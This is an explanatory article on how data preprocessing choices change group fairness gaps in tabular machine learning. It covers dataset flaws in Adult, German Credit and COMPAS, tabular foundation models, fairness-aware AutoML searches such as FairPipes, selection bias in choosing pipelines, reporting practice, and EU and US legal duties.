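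An experimenter can use a paired bootstrap to estimate how much the stage effect might vary with a different sample of test people. The bootstrap repeatedly draws people from the test set with replacement, keeps both predictions for each person together, and recalculates the effect. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) did this with 1,000 test documents and 10,000 draws, then repeated it for models trained with five seeds and counted how many of the intervals included zero. Repeating it across seeds matters because a bootstrap of one pair of trained models doesn't measure how retraining would change the effect.

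The number of seeds depends on the size of the effect. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), a study of speech models, calculates how many runs each configuration needs for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the usual 5% significance level. Its figures match the standard formula

seeds per pipeline ≈ 15.7 × (σ/d)²

where σ is the standard deviation between seeds and d is the difference to detect. If SPD varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.03, detecting a stage effect of 0.025 takes about 23 seeds per pipeline, while an effect of 0.10 takes two. With one run each, two pipelines would have to differ by more than 2.77σ, or 0.083, to exceed the seed noise. The speech study estimated σ from six runs and warns that its seed counts are accurate only to an order of magnitude. More seeds also can't make up for a small test set. With 93 women in the test set, one changed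 prediction still moves their approval rate by more than a percentage point.

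## Do the findings hold for other datasets and newer models?

Ordinary preprocessing also changes gaps between groups in newer census data, but a particular stage may have a different effect there than in Adult, German Credit or COMPAS, which all have defects that affect the results. The newest models for tabular data do much of the preprocessing internally. Their group gaps are similar to those of older classifiers, but there is little evidence on how individual preprocessing stages change these gaps.

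### Adult's income threshold

The Adult dataset labels each person by whether they earned more than $50,000. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) points out that this threshold was high for 1994, when the median American income was $26,000. About 24% of people earned more than $50,000, but only 12% of Black people and 11% of women did.

A rule that predicts a low income for every woman is right about 89% of the time. Logistic regression was right for 92.7% of women and 91.4% of Black people, compared with 85% of everyone. Most of the accuracy for these two groups comes from predicting a low income for people who seldom have a high one, so it isn't good evidence that the model works well for disadvantaged groups.

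Ding and colleagues traced the Adult dataset to its census source and rebuilt it with exact incomes, so they could set the income threshold anywhere from $6,000 to $70,000. The accuracy of boosted trees and the gaps between groups varied substantially with the threshold. Equalising approval rates reduced accuracy much more at thresholds near $25,000 than near $50,000. *FETA* (2022), which develops fairness methods for neural networks, uses the rebuilt data with a threshold of $30,000 because unfairness was most severe near that value.

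The income threshold also affects what preprocessing does. Balancing the classes acts roughly like moving the classifier's cut-off from 0.5 to the share of people with the favourable label, which is 0.24 in Adult. If the threshold were the median income, half the people would have the favourable label and balancing would change almost nothing. The large effects of balancing on Adult therefore depend partly on the threshold someone chose when preparing the dataset.

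### German Credit and COMPAS

German Credit is small, and its only column about sex combines sex with marital status and doesn't reliably reveal sex. Even so, Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024), in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, found that 10 of the 22 publications in their sample that used the dataset reported extracting sex from it.

This weakens several results in earlier sections. The 0.122 change in SPD from using PCA and SelectKBest together is valid for the two groups as coded, but those groups weren't reliably women and men. The result still shows that preprocessing can change the gap between groups, but it is weak evidence of how lenders' pipelines treat women. Comparisons by age avoid this problem.

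The COMPAS data come from a single county in Florida. Policing and court practices differ between places, so a preprocessing stage that narrows the racial gap in COMPAS might not do so in data from elsewhere.

### What the census-based replacements changed

Ding and colleagues also created five new prediction tasks from the American Community Survey, which goes to about 3.5 million households a year. Their software package, folktables, provides each task for all 50 states and Puerto Rico in each year from 2014 to 2018. The table shows the national versions for 2018.

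| Task: predict whether a person... | Rows | Accuracy of always predicting the commoner outcome | Accuracy of boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| earns more than $50,000 | 1,664,500 | 63.1% | 79.7% |
| has public health insurance | 1,138,289 | 70.2% | 78.5% |
| has the same address as a year ago | 620,937 | 73.6% | 75.7% |
| has a job | 3,236,107 | 56.7% | 78.5% |
| commutes for more than 20 minutes | 1,466,648 | 56.3% | 65.0% |

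With this many rows, chance matters much less, except for very small groups. Larger datasets didn't necessarily have smaller gaps between groups, though. The results also depend on where the data come from. The effects of bias-reduction methods varied greatly between states, and training in one state and testing in another could raise or lower accuracy and fairness. The effects of ordinary preprocessing stages probably vary between states too, but these comparisons didn't include them.

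The new tasks also involve arbitrary choices. The income task keeps the $50,000 threshold so that it can replace Adult, although Ding and colleagues offer other thresholds. About 37% of the people in the 2018 data earned more than $50,000, so the threshold is less extreme than it was in 1994. The address task includes only people aged 18 to 35, and boosted trees beat a constant prediction by two percentage points. A model that gives nearly everyone the same prediction will have small gaps between groups however the data is preprocessed.

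### One dataset name, many datasets

Two papers that report results "on COMPAS" may have used quite different data. Simson and colleagues examined how 142 publications used 36 tabular datasets, covering 280 combinations of publication and dataset.

COMPAS has six racial categories. Of the 69 publications that used it, 59 gave enough detail to reconstruct what they did with race. Only one kept the full data. Of the other 58, 38 dropped some groups and 20 merged groups, and none treated Asian or Native American defendants as separate groups. Only two groups remained in 53 of the 59 publications.

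As in the multiverse study, dropping or merging groups can change the reported gap even if the predictions stay the same. Dropping people before training also changes the model.

Readers often can't tell what the researchers did. Among 262 prediction experiments, the information given was not enough to identify the outcome in 16% and the protected attribute in 9%. Readers would have to guess the input columns in 13% of the experiments and couldn't reconstruct them at all in another 37%. Source code was available for only 39% of the 280 combinations.

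Simson and colleagues tested whether differences in data preparation matter using the Bank Marketing dataset, which nine articles had prepared in seven ways. The articles used two versions of the file, chose age, job or marital status as the protected attribute, and divided people into age groups in three ways. Simson and colleagues trained 13 models on each of the seven prepared datasets, with 10 train-test splits, and ranked the models by F1 and by equalized odds difference.

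The F1 rankings were similar across versions, with an average correlation of 0.747. The fairness rankings had an average correlation of only 0.04, so knowing the fairest model in one version barely helped identify the fairest in another. In one run, the second-fairest model in one version was the second-least fair in another.

This is a good reason not to compare fairness rankings between papers, but inconsistent preparation may not be the only cause of the disagreement. Groups are defined by age in some versions and by job or marital status in others, and there is no reason to expect the same model to be fairest for all of them. Chance could also change the rankings, since the models' equalized odds differences spanned only about 0.10 on average within a version. Comparing rankings from different splits of the same version would show how much of the disagreement is due to chance.

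The publications date from 2021 or earlier, but a check of papers from 2023 found largely the same practices, apart from rapid adoption of the folktables data. Researchers can still drop groups when they use this better data. For example, *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* uses folktables but includes only white and Black Americans in its comparisons by race.

Some groups are missing from the research. None of the 36 datasets records religion. Three include information on disability or health, but no publication in the sample used it as a protected attribute. Simson's thesis also presents FairGround, a collection of 44 datasets with default preparation steps. Researchers can depart from the defaults but must do so explicitly.

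### How fair are tabular foundation models?

Most of the evidence in earlier sections concerns logistic regression, nearest neighbours, random forests and boosted trees. Tabular foundation models now outperform these classifiers on standard benchmarks. Developers pretrain these models on a large number of tables, many of them artificial. Given a new table, the model takes the labelled rows (the context) as input and predicts the labels of the remaining rows without further training.

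*Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* compared two tabular foundation models, TabICLv2 and TabPFNv2.5, with older classifiers on 120 folktables tasks. The table shows the average accuracy and average absolute gaps.

| Model | Accuracy | SPD | Equalized odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 | 0.771 | 0.120 | 0.140 |
| TabPFNv2.5 | 0.770 | 0.121 | 0.145 |
| Random forest | 0.745 | 0.113 | 0.147 |
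| XGBoost | 0.744 | 0.116 | 0.144 |
| Logistic regression | 0.728 | 0.107 | 0.134 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.716 | 0.106 | 0.139 |

The two foundation models seem to predict better than the older classifiers with about the same fairness gaps, although the paper describes them as the least fair. Their average SPD is at most 0.015 larger than that of any older classifier, and the random forest has the largest equalized odds difference.

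*Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens* (Liu, Khalil and Goel, 2026) also found that TabPFN was usually more accurate than older classifiers but not consistently fairer. The study used the same scaled and one-hot encoded data for every model, so its results don't show the effects of scaling or encoding.

### Which preparation choices remain?

Tabular foundation models still preprocess data, but they do much of it inside the model. *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes a model that averages predictions from several differently transformed copies of the table. The transformations include robust, standard and quantile scaling, and some copies gain extra columns from a technique closely related to PCA. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes a successor with simpler preprocessing. This model flags missing values and uses both the standardised value of each entry and its rank within the column,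 which stays the same if the column is log-transformed.

A developer can't easily measure the effect of these internal stages by training a version without them. Stages before the model are easier to test. In *Do Tabular Foundation Models Still Need Feature Engineering?*, Wu, Dong and colleagues (2026) applied 26 steps, including scaling, encoding, binning and feature selection, to 12 versions of TabPFN and TabICL. They used 13 datasets, including German Credit, with 30 splits each.

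The preprocessing steps helped newer models less. For classification, the best step for each dataset typically raised F1 by 1.21 percentage points with the first TabPFN but by only 0.25 with TabPFN-3, even though Wu and colleagues picked the best step after seeing the results. On a dataset of aircraft wing noise, TabICLv2 had the same average error to four decimal places whether the columns were unscaled, standard-scaled or min-max-scaled. Dividing the columns into equal-width bins more than tripled the error, because a model can't recover the information that binning discards.

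Wu and colleagues measured predictive performance, not fairness. A preprocessing step that no longer affects F1 could still change the gap between groups. No published study seems to have varied these steps with a tabular foundation model and measured group gaps.

Developers also still prepare data outside the model. The core version of TabPFN-3.5 needs text columns converted to numbers, although a commercial version accepts raw text. The benchmark *OmniTabBench* (2026) notes that TabPFN has built-in preprocessing, but still fills missing numerical values with column averages and transforms numerical columns before any model receives them.

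Another choice is which rows to put in the context. In *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models*, Kenfack, Ebrahimi Kahou and Aïvodji (2025) varied the number of rows from 100 to 5,000 with TabPFN. Accuracy rose substantially, while the gaps grew slightly and then levelled off after about 700 rows. Using equal numbers from each group narrowed the gaps only marginally. Keeping only people whose group was hard to predict narrowed them much more. On Adult, this reduced SPD from 17.0 to 5.5 percentage points, while accuracy fell from 85.7% to 82.1%.

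Losing more rows from some groups than others can widen or narrow the gap, as it can with older classifiers. Liu and colleagues used samples of 500 people and removed 70% of one subgroup. On Adult, the subgroup was women with long working hours, and TabPFN's average SPD for race and sex rose from 0.16 to 0.23. On a law school dataset, it was minority students with high admission test scores, and the average fell from 0.19 to 0.15.

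Stronger models may also find information that a preparation step was meant to hide. Kenfack and colleagues tested correlation removal, a bias-reduction method that adjusts every column so that it no longer has a linear relationship with group membership. On the folktables income task, SPD rose from 0.14 to 0.26. (The paper prints these figures as percentages, probably by mistake.)

The adjustment revealed each person's group. For example, if it adds 1.3 to every woman's age and subtracts 0.9 from every man's, the decimals show who is a woman. In this task, TabPFN could identify the group of 77% of test people before the adjustment and 100% after it. When Kenfack and colleagues adjusted only the context rows, that share fell to 54%, and the gaps became narrower than with no adjustment.

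An ordinary preprocessing step could leave a similar trace of group membership. If a bank fills in missing incomes with group means, everyone in a group who left the question blank gets the same unusual number. A model could use that number to identify their group even if the table has no group column.

### Pipelines written by language models

Developers increasingly ask language models to write machine learning pipelines. In *From If-Statements to ML Pipelines*, Bui, Heilmann and colleagues (2026) asked ten language models for code to solve seven prediction tasks, such as assessing credit or predicting reoffending. The prompts listed the available columns and let the model choose which to use. The generated code used protected attributes, such as race, sex and age, as inputs in about 88% of cases.

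The language models left out some attributes. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, used 89% of the protected attributes but only 11% of the deliberately irrelevant ones, such as favourite colour. General instructions to avoid bias were ineffective.

Bui and colleagues didn't run the code, so they measured a risk rather than a gap in predictions between groups. Including a protected attribute often widens that gap, but so can leaving it out, as the rent records example showed. The study used fairly old models, including GPT-5 Mini and Llama 3.3, so current ones may behave differently.

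In *Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?*, Richter, Stoyanovich and Schelter (2026) did run the pipelines, but for images instead of tables. They asked two AI agents, AIDE and MLZero, to build skin cancer classifiers. Each agent ran seven times with each of four prompts, which ranged from no mention of fairness to specific methods for improving it across skin tones.

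The agents' pipelines had an AUC at least 10 points below dermatologists' decisions. They were also less accurate and less fair than pipelines written by experts, and varied more between runs. With the most detailed prompt, all seven of AIDE's pipelines included steps meant to improve fairness, often by giving some skin tones more weight, but the gaps didn't narrow. Their AUC for the darkest skin was often close to that of random guessing, which reweighting couldn't fix.

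Both agents used language models from 2025, such as GPT-4.1, so these results are a poor guide to what the best agents can do now. Measurements of fairness gaps between groups in AI-written tabular pipelines are still hard to find.

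## How should a pipeline be chosen and its fairness reported?

A developer should decide on the fairness metric, the groups and the selection rule before seeing any results. They should then compare pipelines on validation data and test only the selected one on data not used to select it. Searching through many pipelines can narrow a gap between groups, but the selected pipeline usually looks fairer on the validation data than it is. A report on its fairness should therefore include how many pipelines the developer tried.

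### A defensible procedure

Suppose the bank has records of 10,000 past borrowers and wants to replace its current pipeline.

1. The bank writes down which prediction is favourable, which groups it will compare, which metric it will use and how much accuracy it would give up. Here it wants the EOD between women and men that is closest to zero, among pipelines whose accuracy is within one percentage point of the current one.
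2. It lists the reasonable options for each stage. Three imputers, two encoders, two scalers and the choice of whether to select columns give 24 pipelines.
3. It sets 2,000 randomly chosen borrowers aside as the test set.
4. It repeatedly splits the other 8,000 into training and validation rows, and fits every stage on the training rows only. All 24 pipelines get the same splits, with several seeds per split.
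5. It picks a pipeline by the rule from step 1, refits it on all 8,000 borrowers and tests it once on the 2,000.

Choosing the groups or the metric after seeing the results would allow fairness hacking. The bank also needs a rule for near-ties, such as keeping the current pipeline unless another beats it by more than the variation between random seeds. The bank can reject the pipeline after a disappointing test result, but if it then tries the runner-up on the same 2,000 people, they are no longer an untouched test set.

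This procedure uses a lot of data. Setting aside a fifth of German Credit would leave only about 62 women in the test set. Nested cross-validation is an alternative that repeats the whole selection inside each of several outer splits and scores the selected pipeline on the held-out part of that split. Different splits may select different pipelines, so the result describes how well the selection procedure works rather than how fair any one pipeline is.

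### Why the winner looks too fair

Suppose 20 pipelines all have a true gap of 0.10 in favour of the privileged group, and each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The lowest of 20 such errors is on average 1.87 standard deviations below zero, so the lowest measured gap averages

0.10 − 1.87 × 0.05 ≈ 0.01

The chosen pipeline is no fairer than the others, and its measured gap on new people will average 0.10 again. If the bank picks the measurement closest to zero instead of the lowest one, the measured gap will be about 0.02. With 200 pipelines, the lowest measurement would average −0.04, which would wrongly suggest that the pipeline favours the unprivileged group.

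Real errors aren't independent, because all the pipelines make predictions for the same people. If the errors have a correlation of 0.75, the lowest of the 20 measurements averages about 0.05, but an unusual validation set can still make every pipeline look fairer than it is.

Pipelines also differ in their true gaps, so part of the selected pipeline's advantage may be real. Suppose the 20 true gaps vary around 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and averaging over splits has reduced the measurement error to 0.02. The lowest measured gap then averages 0.047, while that pipeline's true gap averages 0.074, so only half of the apparent improvement over the 0.10 average is real.

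A final test on new people removes this selection bias but not ordinary sampling error. With a standard error of 0.05, a true gap of 0.10 could still be measured as anywhere from about 0 to 0.20.

### FairPipes

Automated machine learning (AutoML) software makes some of a developer's choices. Most systems search for the classifier and settings that predict best, while fairness-aware versions also score the gaps between groups.

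FairPipes, which González Zelaya developed for the 2022 thesis, searches through preprocessing stages. It has six encoders, three imputers, five scaling options, three resampling options and a choice of whether to select columns. The last three stages can run in any of six orders, so there are 6 × 3 × 5 × 3 × 2 × 6 = 3,240 pipelines. FairPipes uses a genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection:

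1. Create ten random pipelines.
2. Train a classifier with each one and score it on a weighted sum of its error rate and its fairness gap.
3. Keep the best pipeline unchanged. Create new ones by swapping one choice between two existing pipelines, with better pipelines more likely to take part.
4. Change some choices at random.
5. Repeat from step 2 for 20 generations.

One run evaluates about 200 of the 3,240 pipelines, or 6%. On the Adult dataset with logistic regression, this took less than 1.5 minutes, compared with 25 minutes for all the pipelines on the same 64-processor machine. With a classifier this fast, a developer could evaluate every pipeline.

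González Zelaya compared FairPipes with a random sample of 210 pipelines on Adult, COMPAS, German Credit and Titanic. The best pipeline from FairPipes was 34% to 55% closer to the best possible score than the best from the random sample, but the random sample was already very close. The biggest difference in score was on German Credit, where FairPipes was on average 0.007 from the best possible score and random sampling was 0.011 away, if the weights on error and unfairness add up to 1.

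No pipeline was best on every dataset. For example, target encoding gave the smallest approval gaps on German Credit, while count encoding, which replaces each category with its frequency, gave the smallest on Titanic. A developer therefore can't assume that the best pipeline for one dataset will be best for another.

The FairPipes experiments show that it searches efficiently, but not that the pipelines it chooses are fairer for new people. FairPipes preprocesses the whole table before splitting it, so oversampling can put copies of the same person's record in both the training and test data, and target encoding can use the outcomes of people in the test data. It also selects pipelines by their test scores and holds out no separate data for a final check.

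### Searching over whole pipelines

*Exploring the impact of fairness-aware criteria in AutoML* has a stronger design. It ran a genetic search with and without fairness in the objective, and scored each winning pipeline on people the search hadn't used. Five splits and 30 seeds gave 150 winning pipelines per dataset for each version of the search. The table shows the averages without and with fairness in the objective.

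| Dataset | Largest gap in positive predictions | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.45 → 0.43 | 0.64 → 0.61 |
| Credit card default | 0.49 → 0.34 | 0.37 → 0.26 |
| Bank Marketing | 0.41 → 0.29 | 0.48 → 0.39 |

The paper reports that fairness improved by 14.5% on average and predictive performance fell by 9.4%. However, averaging the percentage changes in its results table gives a 10.5% gain in fairness and an 11.5% loss in performance, a less favourable trade-off than reported. In the credit card data, the fairness-aware pipelines identified 26% of the people who defaulted, down from 37%. Predicting default less often also limits how large the gap between groups can be.

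Very small groups probably affected the search too. It compared the groups defined by every combination of the sensitive attributes, such as age, race and sex in Adult, and took the largest difference between any two. The equalized odds difference on Adult was 0.99 without the fairness objective and 0.97 with it. Values this close to the maximum suggest that a few people determined the result, as in the multiverse study, in which case the search was partly optimising noise.

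The choice of metric also matters for other searches. In *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation*, Saini and Hernandez (2025) used a genetic algorithm to choose a weight for each training row to reduce bias. They found that the size of the benefit depended strongly on the fairness objective.

### A search that still has no results

Voria, Di Matteo and colleagues (2024) plan another genetic search, called FATE, in *Data Preparation for Fairness-Performance Trade-Offs*. They argue that developers already know practices such as scaling and resampling, and may adopt them more readily than specialised fairness methods. FATE would combine such practices, and the researchers would compare the result with three bias-reduction methods, including reweighing and Fair-SMOTE, on German Credit, Adult and a heart disease dataset.

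The paper is a registered report, which sets out a study's methods before the researchers run it. The completed study doesn't seem to have appeared, as Voria's *Curriculum Vitæ*, which includes publications from 2026, lists only the registered report. In the related paper *Fairness on a budget, across the board*, Parziale, Voria and colleagues found that the effectiveness of such practices depended on the dataset and configuration.

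The plan's fairness score adds the absolute values of SPD, EOD and the ratio of approval rates, and treats lower totals as fairer. This is a mistake because SPD and EOD should be 0, but the ratio should be 1. Suppose one pipeline approves 60% of each group and has equal true positive rates. Its score is 0 + 0 + 1 = 1. Another approves 30% of the privileged group, including half of its qualified members, and nobody from the unprivileged group. Its score is 0.3 + 0.5 + 0 = 0.8, so the plan would rank it as fairer than the first.

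| | SPD | EOD | Ratio | Fairness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Nobody approved in the unprivileged group | −0.30 | −0.50 | 0 | 0.8 |

The search would count the second pipeline as fairer. Using the ratio's distance from 1 would fix this. Voria and colleagues probably intended something similar, since the scores in their worked example are close to zero.

The planned comparison could also favour FATE unfairly. Voria and colleagues intend to choose its best settings on the same datasets they later use to compare it with the other methods. FATE would then have far more chances than any other method to score well by luck.

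### Tools for checking stages

FairPrep (Schelter et al., 2019) helps researchers run experiments correctly by fitting the preparation steps on training data and keeping the test data separate until they have chosen a model. It also lets them include rows with missing values.

mlinspect, which Grafberger, Stoyanovich and Schelter introduced in 2021, examines existing Python pipelines. It works out the sequence of operations from the code and measures how each one changes the make-up of the data. For example, if a filter reduces the unprivileged group's share of the rows from 20% to 12%, mlinspect can point to the filter. It can also keep track of group membership after the pipeline has dropped the group column.

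*Fairness-Monitoring in Data Preparation Pipelines* (Epple, 2024) describes a similar tool that monitors a table's size, balance and sparsity. If the finished model fails a fairness check, the tool looks for the stages that may be responsible. Epple defines a sparse table as one with many blanks or zeros. One-hot encoding makes a table sparser by that definition, even though it loses no information.

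These tools can find suspicious stages quickly, but the make-up of a table is an unreliable guide to the predictions. The COMPAS filter removed a larger share of men than of women, but it had almost no effect on the measured racial gap. A scaler can change who gets a loan without changing any group's share of the rows. A developer still needs to train the pipeline with and without the suspicious stage to measure its effect.

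*Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (2025) presents a framework called FairPrep, which is unrelated to the earlier FairPrep. It evaluates models trained with and without a bias-reduction method at 99 cut-offs from 0.01 to 0.99, but it doesn't evaluate the stages of an ordinary pipeline separately.

### Is it worth searching for a smaller gap?

The main argument for searching across pipelines is model multiplicity. Equally accurate pipelines can have different fairness gaps, so a developer who looks only at accuracy may pick one with a large gap when another has a small one. Guha and colleagues, for example, usually found a cleaning technique that didn't worsen fairness. Software also makes it easier to compare many options. Weerts, Pfisterer and colleagues (2023) add in *Can Fairness be Automated?* that developers can reuse the search process, even though a solution for one problem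 rarely suits another.

One objection is that a search can satisfy the metric without making decisions fairer. In an extreme example from the 2025 FairPrep paper, a method that learns a new representation of the data changed all 1,000 labels in German Credit to "good risk". This reduced the gap in labels between the groups to zero, but the data no longer contained any information about who repays.

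A limit on how much accuracy the pipeline can lose would rule out most such solutions, though perhaps not on German Credit, where approving everyone is right 70% of the time. The developer should therefore also check each group's approval rate and true positive rate. The fairness metric alone won't show whether the gap narrowed because the privileged group lost correct approvals.

A fairness gain may also disappear when the developer retrains the pipeline. The untouched test set can't rule this out, because it tests only one trained model. That model may have a small gap on new people, while the same pipeline trained with another seed or on next year's data has a large one. Choosing a pipeline by its average results over several splits and seeds makes this less likely, but the developer should still repeat the fairness test after each retraining.

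Changing the classifier is riskier still. In *Task-tailored Pre-processing*, Sohn, Lin and Song (2026) point out that earlier bias-reduction methods designed for a particular prediction task do not guarantee fairness when organisations share prepared data with others who train their own models. They derive conditions under which their own method does. A search over ordinary stages normally has no such guarantee, so if the bank selected its pipeline with logistic regression and then switches to boosted trees, it needs to compare pipelines again.

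Perhaps the most serious objection is that a search does not identify why the groups differ. Black and colleagues argue that developers should look for the source of a gap and change the choice that caused it, instead of forcing a metric towards zero. For instance, if the bank's records wrongly list some unprivileged borrowers as defaulters, no combination of scalers and encoders will correct those records. EOD will also be misleading because it relies on the same records.

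But finding the cause is hard. Black and colleagues taught 37 graduate students, all of whom had studied machine learning, how each step of development can cause harm. When the students then discussed a real-world application in groups, they had trouble linking the harms to plausible causes, and the causes to plausible remedies. One group suggested that a child welfare tool disadvantaged Black families because it recorded only three racial categories, an explanation the researchers considered implausible.

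A search can help with this if the developer treats its results as clues. Suppose the pipelines with a missingness indicator consistently have smaller gaps. The bank could ask why some applicants leave their income blank, and might find that the form doesn't suit people with irregular work. Changing the form may help them more than any imputer. Weerts and colleagues similarly conclude that fairness can't be automated, but fairness-aware AutoML can be a useful tool for people who work on fairness.

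### What to report

A reader needs enough information to judge both the result and how the developer arrived at it. Here is a short report on the bank's invented search:

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Favourable prediction | Loan approved |
| Selection rule, fixed in advance | EOD closest to zero, with accuracy within 1 point of the current pipeline |
| Pipelines compared | 24 |
| Validation EOD, current pipeline | −0.10 |
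| Validation EOD, all pipelines | −0.14 to −0.04 |
| Validation EOD, chosen pipeline | −0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.01 between seeds |
| Test: qualified women approved | 504 of 630 (80%) |
| Test: qualified men approved | 670 of 770 (87%) |
| Test EOD | −0.07, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to −0.03 |

The pipeline with an EOD of −0.04 lost too much accuracy, so the rule excluded it. The test result is slightly worse than the validation result, which isn't surprising for a pipeline selected by a search. If the bank reported only the −0.05, readers would get too favourable an impression.

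The full report should also list the stages in order with their settings, and show how many people from each group remain after every stage that removes rows. It should include the results for all 24 pipelines and, if possible, the code. Black and colleagues propose "pipeline cards" to help developers consider the whole pipeline when they work on fairness.

### Legal duties

Article 10 of the EU AI Act covers the data that developers use to train, validate and test high-risk AI systems, which include most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. It requires suitable practices for data preparation steps such as labelling, cleaning and aggregation. Developers must examine the data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination and take appropriate measures against them. The data must be sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The article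 doesn't prescribe a fairness metric or a maximum gap between groups.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules.

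Under US disparate impact law, a practice that disadvantages a protected group can be illegal even if nobody intended to discriminate. A company that can justify the practice may still have to replace it if a less discriminatory alternative serves the same purpose. Black and colleagues suggest that pipeline searches like the one for Upstart have a legal advantage here, because they can use group labels only to compare finished models.

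The federal government has since moved away from enforcing disparate impact rules. In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 made such enforcement a low priority for agencies, and in November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate impact from its rules on equal access to credit. But an executive order can't repeal a statute, so workers can still sue over disparate impact under federal employment law, including when an employer refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative. States can also enforce their own discrimination laws.
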